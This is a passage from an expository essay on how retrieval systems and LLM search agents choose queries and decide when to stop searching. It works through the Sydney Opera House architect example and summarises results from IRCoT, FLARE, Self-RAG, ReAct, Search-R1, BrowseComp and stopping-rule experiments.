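The second passage may look very little like the question, which doesn't contain the name "Utzon". Suppose vectors had just two entries, the first for the Opera House and the second for the education of architects. (Real vectors have no such labels.) The question might be at (3, 2). A history of the building at (4, 0) scores 12, and a visitor's guide at (3, 0) scores 9. The passage on Utzon's schooling, at (0, 4), scores only 8. So does a passage on any other architect's schooling, and Wikipedia has many of those. A real encoder may do better if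 its training text often mentioned Utzon and the Opera House together, but it would be relying on an association learned beforehand, and a less famous building would be harder.

Increasing k makes it more likely that the retrieved passages include the answer, but it also brings in more near misses. In tests by Cuconasu and colleagues, the top passage contained the answer for 25% of questions with their main retriever and 30% with BM25. Retrieving ten passages raised these figures to 61% and 67%, but the team got the best results with three to five. For the Opera House, the extra passages would include many more about the building. One might describe the education of Peter Hall, the architect who completed it after Utzon resigned, and would be a strong distractor.

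Even retrieving both of the right passages might not be enough. In the 2020 formula, BART reads each passage separately, so its input never contains both facts at once. (Lewis and colleagues had a second version that could rely on different passages for different tokens, but it still considered one passage at a time for each token.) Putting both passages in a single prompt fixes this but makes usefulness harder to measure. If the model has no information about Utzon, it may not produce the right answer from either passage alone. The formula for u then gives each passage a value of zero, even though the two together are sufficient. Zhang, Bi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and *Beyond Relevance* treats usefulness that depends on the other passages as a separate problem.

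*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) judges the retrieved text as a whole. The text counts as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, even if that answer is false. A model may combine facts from the text but may not fill in missing links. For example, if the question is where Bob was born, text that says only that his mother was born in New York is insufficient. Likewise, the passage on Utzon's schooling is insufficient until another passage connects him to the Opera House.

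A language model applied this definition after matching human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. In Musique, a dataset whose questions each combine two to four simpler ones, the model labeled the text insufficient for 55.4% of the questions, even though each comes with 20 passages.

Models often answered even when the retrieved text was insufficient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84% of questions without retrieved text and only 52% with it. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figure fell from 100% to 19%. Some of the extra answers were right. Across the question sets, leading models of 2024 answered between 35% and 62% of questions correctly from insufficient text. The team attributes most of this to facts the models had learned in training, and some to lucky guesses on questions with few possible answers. A model that has learned who designed the Opera House, for example, needs only the passage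 on Utzon's schooling. But the models also gave many wrong answers when they should have declined, so retrieving text on the right topic can make a model less likely to decline even when the text lacks the information it needs.

### Relevance fixed in advance

The successes of one-shot retrieval are stronger evidence for relevance without goals than BM25 is. The 2020 system has no task goal and no concerns of its own, yet it learned to prefer passages that help answer a question over passages that are merely on the same topic. It learned this standard in training, using answers that people had written, but no person has to apply the standard to new questions.

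One-shot retrieval fails on the Opera House question because it can't use what it finds first to decide what to look for next. The lack of a concern doesn't explain the failure, since the librarian who looks up poisons for a patron could find Utzon's school just as easily, by reading that he designed the building and then looking him up.

A defender of goal-free relevance could blame this limitation on the collection and propose storing combinations of passages to prepare for two-step questions, but it takes much less work to wait until a question has been asked and the first results are in. The 21 million passages make about 220 trillion pairs, and some questions would need combinations of three. Nearly all the pairs would be worthless, and someone would have to decide which to keep without knowing the questions, which is close to the problem that defeated Dennett's robots. The history of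 the building at the top of the list probably contains Utzon's name, but the model reads it only after its one search, so it can't use the name to search again.

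## How does a system that searches repeatedly choose its next query?

In iterative retrieval, a system searches several times, and its later queries depend on what the earlier ones returned. For example, a system that retrieves a history of the Sydney Opera House can find the architect's name, Jørn Utzon, and then search for him. Unless the model had learned Utzon's name in training, it could not have written the second query before reading the first result.

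The new query changes the ranking a great deal. The vectors in the earlier toy example had one entry for the Opera House and one for the education of architects. If we add a third for Utzon, the question is (3, 2, 0), the history of the building is (4, 0, 1), the passage on Utzon's schooling is (0, 4, 3), and a passage on another architect's schooling is (0, 4, 0). Against the question, the history still scores 12 and both schooling passages score 8. Against a query about Utzon's education, (0, 2, 3), the passage on his schooling scores 17, the one on the other architect's schooling scores 8, and the history scores 3.

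Blind feedback, an older technique, also builds a second query by adding words from the top results of the first. But it chooses words by how often they occur, so it might add "harbour" and "concrete" along with "Utzon". A language model can pick out just the name, because the page describes Utzon as the architect and the question is about the architect. This partly answers Shanahan's point about bananas and mandolins, that a person had supplied the words, since no person supplied "Utzon".

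The main methods for producing such queries differ in how much they leave to the model.

### Using the last sentence as the query

In *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning one sentence at a time and used each sentence as the next query, which left the system very little choice. Their example is a question about which country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured in. The ride's Wikipedia page doesn't give the country, but the model can infer from it that the company Mack Rides made the ride. The model writes this inference as a sentence, and a search with that sentence finds evidence about the company.

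A method called IRCoT first retrieves a few paragraphs, using the question as the query. The model reads them and writes one sentence of reasoning. The software uses that sentence as the next query, adds the new paragraphs to the old ones, and has the model write another sentence. This repeats until a sentence contains the words "answer is" or the model has written eight sentences. The model then answers the question in a separate step, using all the paragraphs.

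For the Opera House, the first sentence might be "Jørn Utzon designed the Sydney Opera House." It doesn't mention studying, so the search works if Utzon's name alone retrieves a page that also mentions his education. BM25, the retriever in these experiments, gives a rare name a lot of weight, but the sentence also matches every page about the building, so some of the new paragraphs may just be about the building again.

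The designers had the system search after every sentence the model wrote, using that sentence as the query. The model chose the wording, guided by a prompt with up to 15 example questions and the reasoning the researchers had written for them.

Even this simple arrangement helped. Khot and colleagues compared it with one-shot retrieval on four sets of multi-hop questions, limiting both methods to 15 paragraphs. With GPT-3, a language model from 2020, repeated search increased the share of needed paragraphs found by 11 to 23 percentage points. Because both methods had the same limit, the improvement must have come from better queries and not from reading more. The answers improved by 7 to 13 points on three of the sets, on a score that measures word overlap with the correct answer. They did not improve on the fourth, where GPT-3 did about as well without any search and had probably learned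 many of the facts in training. With repeated search, a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) also beat one-shot retrieval with GPT-3, which was 58 times larger.

### Searching when a word is doubtful

IRCoT searches after every sentence, whether or not the model needs more information. In *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) proposed FLARE, which searches only when the model's confidence seems low. The model drafts its next sentence without searching. If every token in the draft has a probability above a threshold, the system keeps the sentence. Otherwise, the system searches and the model rewrites it.

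Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and the draft is "Jørn Utzon studied in Stockholm", with a probability of only 0.2 for "Stockholm". Searching with the whole draft could return pages about Stockholm, so FLARE removes the doubtful word and searches for "Jørn Utzon studied in". In another version, a second model writes a question that the doubtful word would answer, here "Where did Jørn Utzon study?" The two versions worked about equally well.

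Unlike IRCoT, FLARE takes its query from the sentence the model is about to write, so the query can show where the missing fact belongs in that sentence. Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of this difference on 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of two-step questions, with a GPT-3.5 model. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

| When the system searches, and with what | Exactly right |
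|---|---|
| Never | 28.2 |
| Once, with the question | 39.4 |
| At every sentence, with the previous sentence | 39.0 |
| At every sentence, with a draft of the next sentence | 48.8 |
| When the model writes a sub-question, as in hand-written examples | 47.8 |
| When the draft contains a doubtful word, with that word removed | 51.0 |

Searching with the previous sentence did no better than searching once, although Khot and colleagues had found a clear benefit on the same questions, possibly because FLARE's experiments discarded the old documents at each new search while IRCoT kept them. Comparing the previous sentence with the next one is fairer because both were tested with the same set-up, and the difference is nearly ten points.

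More searching did not always improve accuracy. On StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions such as whether a pear would sink in water, a single search lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 68.6%, while FLARE raised it to 77.3%. FLARE's accuracy fell when its threshold was so high that it searched for more than half of its sentences.

A low probability is only a rough sign that the model lacks a fact. A word can be improbable because several others would do equally well, and a model can give a high probability to something false, in which case FLARE does not search. The probability is also not directly related to what the user wants to know. If the draft mentions Utzon's year of birth and the model gives that year a low probability, FLARE will look it up, even though the question is about his education. The probabilities come from training, and the designers chose the threshold by trying different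 values on a separate set of questions.

### Learning when to search from another model's labels

A model can also learn to signal for a search. In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to insert special markers in its text. One kind of marker indicates whether a search would help. Others indicate whether a retrieved passage is relevant to the request, whether it supports the sentence the model wrote from it, and how useful the response is on a scale from 1 to 5.

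When the model produces the marker for a search, the retriever looks for passages using the request together with the sentence just written. The model then writes one possible next sentence from each passage, and the software gives each sentence a score:

score = p(sentence) + w₁ × relevance + w₂ × support + w₃ × usefulness

Here p(sentence) is the probability of the sentence itself. The other quantities are the probabilities the model gives to the best grade of each kind. Whoever runs the system sets the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃.

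Suppose the weights are 1, 1 and 0.5, and the retriever has found two passages for the Opera House question. One is the short biography of Utzon, and the other describes the education of Peter Hall, who completed the building. The scores below use invented numbers.

| Sentence written from | Probability | Relevance | Support | Usefulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life of Utzon | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
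| Education of Peter Hall | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The sentence about Hall is the more probable continuation of the text, and its passage supports it fairly well. The system still chooses the other sentence because the relevance grade measures how well each passage fits the user's request, which FLARE's probabilities do not measure.

The standard behind these grades came from GPT-4, a much larger model. Asai and colleagues wrote instructions for each kind of marker, including one for judging whether web documents would help produce a better response, and had GPT-4 label between 4,000 and 20,000 examples of each kind. They then trained a smaller "critic" model to reproduce the labels. It agreed with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time on most kinds, and they used it to insert markers into a large collection of training texts. The final model learned from those texts to predict the markers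 along with the words. When it signals that a search would help, it is therefore predicting how GPT-4 would have labelled the case under the researchers' instructions.

Self-RAG is still a common baseline, and *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026) includes it as a strong one. But Self-RAG needs labels for each kind of decision, which makes it laborious to extend, and newer search agents mostly use other training methods.

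### Searching as one action among several

In the methods so far, software checks the model's text for a sign that a search is needed. The alternative is to give the model a set of actions, including searching, and let it choose one at each step. A language model that works this way is called a search agent.

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) let a model open a Wikipedia page by name and read its first five sentences, find the next sentence on that page containing a given phrase, or finish with an answer. Before each action, the model wrote a "thought" in ordinary English. For the Opera House question, it might write that it needs to find the architect and then the architect's school. It might then open the building's page, find Utzon's name, and open his page. The model chose these steps by continuing a prompt that contained six similar questions, for which people had written out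 the thoughts and actions, without a threshold or marker to trigger each search.

ReAct's results were mixed. On multi-hop questions from a set called HotpotQA, PaLM, a large Google model, gave exactly the right answer 27.4% of the time with ReAct, 29.4% when it reasoned without searching, and 25.7% when it acted without thoughts. On a fact-checking task, ReAct scored 60.9% and reasoning without search scored 56.3%. Yao and colleagues had deliberately made the search tool weak. In 23% of the failures they sampled, a search had returned nothing useful and the model had trouble finding a better query afterwards. Another 47% were reasoning errors, which included getting stuck in a loop of the same thoughts and actions.

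A model's written thoughts may not be the plan that determines its next query. A model that writes "I need to find the architect's school" and then searches for it may only be following the pattern of the examples in its prompt. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success to a close similarity between those examples and the task, and finds that interleaving thoughts with actions was not the cause. The finding comes from tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, so it may not apply to search.

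OpenAI had already built a search agent with more actions and a good deal of training. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 commands to search with Bing, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, go back, save a quotation, and stop browsing and answer. At each step the model received a new written summary of the question, the current page and a few other things, which was its only memory of the previous steps.

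WebGPT's standards came from people in two ways. First, the team recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the same commands to answer questions and trained the model to imitate them, so it learned to write the kinds of queries those people had typed. Second, people compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and the team trained a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. The best version of WebGPT made 64 complete attempts at each question and kept the answer with the highest predicted rating. Human judges preferred its answers 68% of the time over those of the model trained only on demonstrations, and 56% of the time over the demonstrators' own answers.

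The reward model rated finished answers with their sources, not individual queries, so a query counted as good if it belonged to an attempt that ended in an answer people would like. Nakano and colleagues suggest that making many attempts helped partly because the model could visit more websites and assess what it found in hindsight.

### Rewarding only the final answer

By 2025, researchers were replacing hand-written examples and labelled markers with reinforcement learning. Search-R1 (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a simple case. Its prompt tells the model to reason whenever it receives new information. The prompt also says that the model may search any number of times if it lacks some knowledge, and should answer if it needs nothing more. When the model marks a piece of text as a query, the harness, which is the ordinary software around a model that passes it tools, budgets and limits,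 runs the search and pastes the top three passages into the text. The model then continues until it answers or reaches a limit on the number of actions.

During training, an attempt's reward depends only on its final answer, and is 1 if that answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model makes four attempts at the Opera House question. In two of them, it searches for Utzon's education and answers correctly. In the other two, it searches for more about the building and gives the university that Peter Hall attended. The average reward is 0.5. One of the two training procedures that Jin and colleagues tested makes attempts with above-average rewards, including their queries, more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. A pointless query in a successful attempt therefore becomes more likely along with the useful one, and training favors the useful queries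 only over many questions.

Training uses only the text that the model wrote and ignores the passages that the harness inserted. Without this restriction, the average score across seven question sets fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

The table compares Search-R1 with other ways of using the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. HotpotQA and Musique both consist of multi-hop questions.

| Method | Average of seven sets | HotpotQA | Musique |
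|---|---|---|---|
| One search, no further training | 30.4 | 29.9 | 5.8 |
| IRCoT, no further training | 23.9 | 13.3 | 7.2 |
| Trained by reward, without search | 27.6 | 24.2 | 8.3 |
| Search-R1 | 43.1 | 43.3 | 19.6 |

IRCoT did worse here than a single search on five of the seven sets and only slightly better on the other two, so searching repeatedly is not enough. Training with reward but without search also averaged lower than a single search. The large improvement came from combining repeated search with reward, and it extended to five sets of questions that the model had not trained on. The model also learned to search more often as training went on. With a model of 3 billion parameters, the improvement was about half as large in relative terms, so learning to search well seems to depend on what the model can already do. *ReSearch* (2025) takes a similar approach, again without giving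 the model any examples of reasoning to imitate.

In Search-R1, people still supply the standard by providing correct answers, but only for the training questions. When someone asks a new question, the model chooses its next query based on what it learned in training, the question and the text so far.

Search agents from 2026 still use ReAct's loop of reasoning, acting and reading, even now that models are trained with reward. They are already trained to use tools, so they no longer need a handful of worked examples to imitate.

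### Plans and delegated searches

Deep research systems add planning to this loop. The large companies publish little about how theirs work, but Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof (2025), in *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, describe an open one in detail. They began with Open Deep Research, which has a language model write one query, opens the top result and answers from that page. Their improved version, ODR+, first has the model list the specific clues in the question, such as names and dates, and write a set of sub-questions, which it puts in a queue.

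ODR+ then takes a sub-question from the queue and uses it directly as a query. The model extracts relevant facts from the retrieved pages, reviews everything gathered so far, and may propose more sub-questions for the queue. The search ends when the model reports an answer with enough confidence or recommends stopping, when the queue is empty, or when the system reaches a limit on time or depth.

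A plan written at the start would not be enough to find out where the architect of the Sydney Opera House studied. It could contain "Who designed the Sydney Opera House?" and "Where did the architect study?", but the second is a poor query because it doesn't name the architect. The model can add a useful query, with Utzon's name in it, to the queue only when it reviews the results of the first search.

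Other systems divide the work between models. *BrowseMaster* (2025) pairs a planner with an executor, using a different version of the model DeepSeek-R1 for each. Delegation adds another possible source for the standard of relevance, the planner's instructions. The executor follows these, while the planner works from the user's question. If the instructions are wrong, the executor can follow them perfectly and still find nothing that helps the user.

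### What repetition buys on hard questions

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests agents on facts that are hard to find but easy to check. According to Allabadi and colleagues, the people who wrote its 1,266 questions began each one with the answer, such as a person or a television series, and then chose several of its properties that together fit nothing else. One question asks for a short-lived television series of the 1990s starring an actor born in Tennessee, another who immigrated from the Caribbean, and a third whose father worked in law enforcement for more than three decades. None of these clues makes a good query, but someone who already has the name of the series can check them quickly.

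The writers made sure that another person could not answer each question within ten minutes, and that neither ChatGPT, with or without browsing, nor an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research could answer it. Ordinary chat models therefore scored low partly because of how the questions were selected. In OpenAI's tests at launch, most systems answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly, while the best research agent, using specialised methods and a great deal of computation, answered about half.

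Experiments with ODR+ give a rough idea of how much repeated searching helps. On 60 BrowseComp questions, ODR+ answered six (10%), while the original program, which used a single query, answered none. Two commercial systems, one from Anthropic and one from Google, also answered none. Allabadi and colleagues also changed how the system splits questions and writes up the answer, and their tests indicate that all of the changes helped, so repeated searching accounts for only part of the improvement.

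BrowseComp scores had risen considerably by 2026, even for models that anyone can download. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, tested four such models independently of their developers, running them on the open web with the same harness and a sample of 200 questions. GLM 5.1 answered 64.0% correctly, DeepSeek V4 Pro 61.5%, Tongyi DeepResearch 42.5% and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B 30.5%. These scores are not strictly comparable with those at the benchmark's launch, which cover the full set of questions. GLM 5.1 made about 65 calls to its search and reading tools per question, and DeepSeek V4 Pro about 81.

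BrowseComp measures persistence and skill in finding information, but its questions are unusual because they were written by starting from the answer and working backwards. A person with a real information need often can't say in advance what would count as an answer.

### Why long searches fail

A wrong answer on BrowseComp could mean that the agent never found the evidence or that it found the evidence and misused it. To distinguish these cases, Liu and Zhu used BrowseComp-Plus, a version with 830 questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. People have marked which documents bear on each question and which are enough to work out the answer. Six agents searched the collection with the same retriever.

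| Agent | Correct answers (%) | Sufficient documents found (%) | Median number of searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0 | 52.0 | 33 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2 | 64.2 | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2 | 63.0 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6 | 75.4 | 21 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2 | 78.2 | 22 |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1 | 78.7 | 14 |

Of the six agents, the one that searched most had the lowest accuracy and the one that searched least had the highest. Accuracy correlated closely with how much of the evidence an agent found. Six agents are too few to prove much, but the same pattern holds within single questions. On the 366 questions where only some agents found a sufficient document, those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. All the agents used the same retriever, so the differences in what they found must come from their queries.

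In five of the six agents, between 52% and 64% of the wrong answers came from searches that never reached a sufficient document. In most of these cases the agent found nothing related to the question, so it had been looking in the wrong area from the start. When an agent ran a large number of searches, it was usually because it couldn't find the evidence and kept looking.

Liu and Zhu also compared successive queries. The weakest agent repeated its previous query almost word for word 5% of the time, compared with 1.5% or less for the other agents. Switching to a completely new angle was not consistently related to success. Sending several queries at once helped slightly, even though no query in a batch can use what the others find.

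Two questions show how much a system's success can depend on the line of search it chooses. The first gives a chain of clues to a US state and asks for its official bird, which is Idaho's mountain bluebird. Kimi K2.6 found the answer by checking the clues against candidate states and capitals. GLM 5.1 misread a clue about a neighbouring country, settled on the Indian state of Uttarakhand, and explained away every clue that didn't fit. The second question asks for the author of an article. GLM 5.1 focused on the interviewer and used that lead to find the author in 19 rounds of searching. Kimi K2.6 tried 54 new angles over 90 rounds without finding the author.

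*SearchAuditor* (2026), which examines failed searches by a different method, attributes more of the failures to later steps. It finds 45.9% of critical errors in the final third of a search, and the most common root cause, at 27.2%, is mishandling candidate answers. This is compatible with Liu and Zhu's results if an agent that starts in the wrong area makes its critical error only later, when it accepts a candidate that doesn't fit, as seems to have happened in the Uttarakhand case.

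It is unclear how much good queries depend on what an agent learned in training and how much on skill in writing queries. An agent that has learned a lot about American state birds can guess "mountain bluebird" and search for confirmation. Liu and Zhu acknowledge that their data can't separate the two. The 2.2% figure does show that the agents' knowledge from training was rarely enough to answer correctly without the documents.

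### Two ways to describe the second query

Suppose an agent is asked where the architect of the Sydney Opera House studied. It reads a history of the building that names Jørn Utzon, then searches for "Jørn Utzon education". One can describe this query as a likely continuation of the text so far, which contains the question and the page with his name. The same description fits every query a language model writes, since it writes queries as it writes everything else, one token at a time.

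One can also describe the query as serving an unmet need. The user wants to know where the architect studied, and the agent has found his name but not his school, so it searches for the school. One could test this description by changing the first page. The agent should have answered without searching again if the page had mentioned Utzon's school, and it should have written the same query if the page had put his name in a footnote.

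The two descriptions are compatible, since a query can be a probable continuation because it asks for the missing fact. But the methods support them to different degrees. In FLARE, the only thing resembling a need is a word the model gave low probability, which may have nothing to do with what the user asked. Self-RAG at least compares each passage with the user's request. Search-R1's training has favoured queries that lead to correct answers, so the model will tend to search for what is missing.

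That tendency could arise because the model keeps track of the question and the information it still lacks, or because it has picked up a habit that usually works, such as searching for whatever name appeared on the last page. Both would produce the same query on the Opera House question. They could lead to different behavior if the first page wrongly credits Peter Hall with the design, and the agent looks up Hall's education and reads that he completed a building someone else designed. An agent that is tracking the question should then drop Hall and find out who the designer was, while one with only the habit may answer with Hall's university. Neither the design of the loop nor a reward for correct answers determines which of these a trained agent will do.

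## When should a search stop, and when do search agents stop?

Suppose a search agent is asked where the architect of the Sydney Opera House studied, and it finds a page that names Copenhagen. It can answer or search again to check. It faces this choice after every result, and whatever determines the choice is the system's stopping rule. Decision theory offers a standard for choosing well, and recent experiments give some idea of how far agents are from it.

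### What one more search is worth

Let a right answer be worth R and a wrong answer nothing. The chance of being right is p now and would be p′ after one more search, averaged over everything the search might return. The search costs c, in the same units as R. Answering now is worth pR on average, and searching once before answering is worth p′R − c. It therefore pays to search again when

(p′ − p) × R > c

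Suppose p = 0.6, p′ = 0.7 and c = 0.5. If R is 1, searching adds 0.1 in expected value, which is less than c, so one should stop. If R is 10, it adds 1, which is more than c, so one should search. The evidence and the probabilities are the same in both cases, and only the value of a right answer differs.

If a wrong answer does damage L, the condition becomes (p′ − p) × (R + L) > c, because a search that turns a wrong answer into a right one gains R and avoids L. L may be close to zero in a quiz about mushrooms, but for the poisoned mushroom-eater it is so large that even a small improvement in the odds justifies many searches.

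Ronald Howard argued in *Information Value Theory* (1966) that the value of a piece of information depends on the consequences of the decision as well as on probabilities. A search system therefore cannot get R, L and c from the documents alone. The user is usually in the best position to supply them but seldom does.

### Looking more than one step ahead

The condition above compares stopping with making exactly one more search, so an agent that follows it can stop when searching further would be much better. Suppose two searches are available, each of which reduces the payoff by 0.1, and R is 1. The chance of a right answer is 0.2 at the start, still 0.2 after the first search, and 0.9 after both. Since the first search alone doesn't improve that chance, the agent stops immediately, with an expected value of 0.2. Making both searches has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

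In the Opera House question, for example, finding Jørn Utzon's name hardly improves a model's chance of naming the right school until the model makes the second search.

Working backwards avoids the mistake. After both searches, the agent's position is worth 0.9. After one, it can stop with 0.2 or search again for 0.9 minus 0.1, so that position is worth 0.8. At the start, it can stop with 0.2 or search for 0.8 minus 0.1, so the start is worth 0.7. In general, a position is worth either pR or the average value of the positions that the next search could lead to minus c, whichever is larger. A search of the open web has too many possible results for anyone to calculate this exactly, so real systems need shortcuts.

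### Giving up on a source

Counting useless results is a good shortcut for deciding when to stop if the search tool may be broken. Suppose the tool has a 20% chance of being broken. A broken tool returns only useless results, while a working one returns something useful 60% of the time. A useful result would raise the chance of a right answer from 20% to 80%. Each useless result makes it more likely that the tool is broken, and we can calculate how much more likely with Bayes' theorem.

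| Useless results in a row | Chance that the tool works | Expected rise in p from one more search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.288 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.222 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.073 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.033 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.0058 |
| 7 | 0.007 | 0.0023 |

If R is 1 and a search costs 0.05, the agent should give up after four useless results in a row. If R is 10, it should give up only after seven. The agent needs to look only one step ahead because every failure makes the next search less promising, so if one more search isn't worthwhile, continuing after it fails won't be either.

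Abraham Wald solved a related problem in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). In his method, a statistician takes observations until the accumulated evidence crosses one of two limits, chosen according to how often each kind of error can be tolerated. Information foraging theory, which Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card developed in the 1990s, takes its stopping rule from biology. An animal feeding on a patch of berries should leave when the patch yields less than the animal could expect to get elsewhere, allowing for the journey. People leave websites in a similar way.

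### Judging results and acting on the judgments

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether search agents give up on a failing source for this kind of reason. It used two-step questions from HotpotQA, each with its own library of ten paragraphs, two of which contained the necessary facts. The agent could take up to eight actions, each a search, a keyword lookup or its final answer.

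The researchers made the tool fail by replacing its result with a paragraph from another question's library. Depending on the condition, the tool always failed, always worked, recovered after one, two or three failures, or failed from the third result onwards. An agent couldn't do well in all of these conditions by always giving up at the first failure or by never giving up, because the tool recovers in some and not in others.

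After each result, the researchers asked the model, in a copy of the conversation, whether that result was useful or useless. They then discarded the copy so the question could not influence what the agent did next.

Most of the agents judged results accurately. Every agent for which the team had records called the broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. (The team had not saved most of Claude Sonnet 5's judgments.) Most agents also called a paragraph with the necessary facts useful 77% to 98% of the time when it first appeared, so they were not simply calling everything useless. Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57% of the time. Search-R1, the agent trained by rewarding correct final answers, also called 89% of genuine results useless, so its judgments of the broken tool mean little.

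Most agents did not act on these judgments. After calling five results in a row useless, Qwen3-8B answered on 1 of 292 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1 of 284, and the larger Qwen3-32B on 19 of 284. On the other questions, they generally kept searching until they ran out of actions and never answered. When the researchers made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer after the fifth useless result, it was right on 114 of the 284 questions, because it had often learned the facts in training.

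The models' own estimates give no support to the idea that the agents kept searching because they expected it to help. The team asked three small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, to estimate their chances of success if they answered now and if they continued. Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing, Qwen2.5-7B overestimated the value of answering now, and Llama-3.1-8B underestimated the value of answering now. Even when Llama-3.1-8B's own estimates favoured answering, it answered at only 32 of 595 opportunities. These estimates are self-reports, which may not reflect what drives the models' choices.

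### Comparing agents at the same step

An agent might stop after a run of useless results only because it has been searching for a while. If the tool fails from the start, the fifth useless result is also the fifth result, so an agent that always answers after five results would appear to be responding to evidence. Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent that stopped based only on how long it had been searching, and it scored well on the measure they had first planned to use.

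They therefore compared histories of the same length. Suppose two agents have each seen five results. One has called all five useless, while the other called the second useful and the last three useless. If agents stop because useless results have accumulated, the first should answer more often. If stopping depends only on how long they have searched or on a deadline, both should answer equally often.

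Without intervention, the four open models were 2 to 11 percentage points less likely to answer after an unbroken run of failures. That could be reasonable, since an agent that has found something useful has more to base an answer on. A second analysis separated the effect of having found something useful from the effect of the run itself. For the three small models, each additional useless result in the run still lowered the chance of answering by 1 or 2 points, when it should have raised it.

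The team wrote down its predictions before testing 300 new questions, and the pattern held. It also held when the failed results were on the right topic but lacked the answer, which is closer to how search fails in practice. The agents judged less accurately in this case and answered somewhat more often, but after five useless results they still answered only 2% to 23% of questions.

### What happens when the prompt explains more

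The agents' instructions had left out the limit of eight actions and the rule that an unanswered question would count as wrong, so their continued searching is easier to excuse. The team tried adding this information, along with several other hints.

Telling the agents that they could answer from memory barely affected two of the small models. It made Qwen3-8B stop much earlier, but indiscriminately. On questions where the tool would have recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered before seeing any genuine result 55% of the time.

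Telling the small models the limit and showing them a counter of remaining actions made them answer far more often. With a broken tool, however, between 51% and 79% of their answers came on the last action. Doubling the limit to sixteen moved the typical answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth and roughly doubled the number of tool calls, with no gain in accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, went from 7.0 calls per question to 14.4, while its success rate with the broken tool went from 5.7% to 5.0%.

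Next, the team added a rule to the prompt telling the models to stop and answer from memory after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed it, while the other two open models answered early regardless of how they had judged the results. Showing the running count after each result did not make the three small models stop when it reached five, so the models had not simply lost count.

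The agents did little better at switching to another source. The researchers added a second search tool that never failed, and in the prompt they recommended using it whenever the first was not helping. With the first tool broken, the two Qwen3 models usually switched quickly, but Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17% of questions by the fourth action. Unlike a forager, none of the four models became clearly more likely to leave the first tool as failures mounted.

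### A rule that the software applies

Finally, the researchers took the decision about when to stop searching away from the model. The harness counted the useless judgments, and after five in a row the agent could only answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the six conditions.

| Agent | Left alone | Told the limit | Rule of five applied by the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
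| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2 | 32.8 | 23.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3 | 31.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 | 46.4 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9 | 58.1 | 57.2 |
| Search-R1 | 40.3 | not tested | 42.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.1 | not tested | 59.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (100 questions) | 63.2 | not tested | 65.3 |

The rule raised every agent's score, though the gain for Claude Sonnet 5 was small enough to be due to chance. When told the limit, the open models did about as well or better without the rule, so accuracy alone doesn't show what determines when an agent stops. Another advantage of the rule was that agents typically answered at the same point even when the limit was doubled.

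The rule worked about as well when a crude detector replaced the model's judgments, marking a result useless if it contained few of the question's words. Marking results useless at random, just as often, did worse by one to three points. Part of the benefit therefore comes from making an agent answer before its actions run out, and part from making it answer at the right time.

Without help, only Claude Sonnet 5 decided when to stop based partly on the evidence. At the same step, it answered 12 percentage points more often when the tool had failed from the start than when it had failed from the third result. Even so, without help it ran out of actions on 45% of the questions where the rule of five took effect. The 12-point difference is an encouraging sign for stronger models, but it comes from an unplanned analysis of 100 questions.

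More reasoning did not have the same effect. When the tool was broken, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions with its reasoning mode on and 11% with it off. But when the tool would have recovered after two failures, the model with reasoning on answered before getting any genuine result 47% of the time, so reasoning had made it quicker to stop in general. Search-R1's training did not produce the missing step either. With a broken tool, it answered after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched to the limit on 45%, and a longer run of failures did not make it more likely to answer.

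The researchers chose the number five because it gave the best results on 100 practice questions. It suits tools that recover after at most three failures. With tools that recover only after five, the rule made Qwen3-8B give up just before the useful results began, which cut its success from 41.0% to 19.7%. The experiment is also artificial in other ways, with libraries of ten paragraphs and mostly small models. Answering from memory is also risky when the facts may have changed. The experiment's best-supported finding is the gap between judgment and action, which appeared in nearly every model and condition the team tested.

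### Is it a mistake to wait for the deadline?

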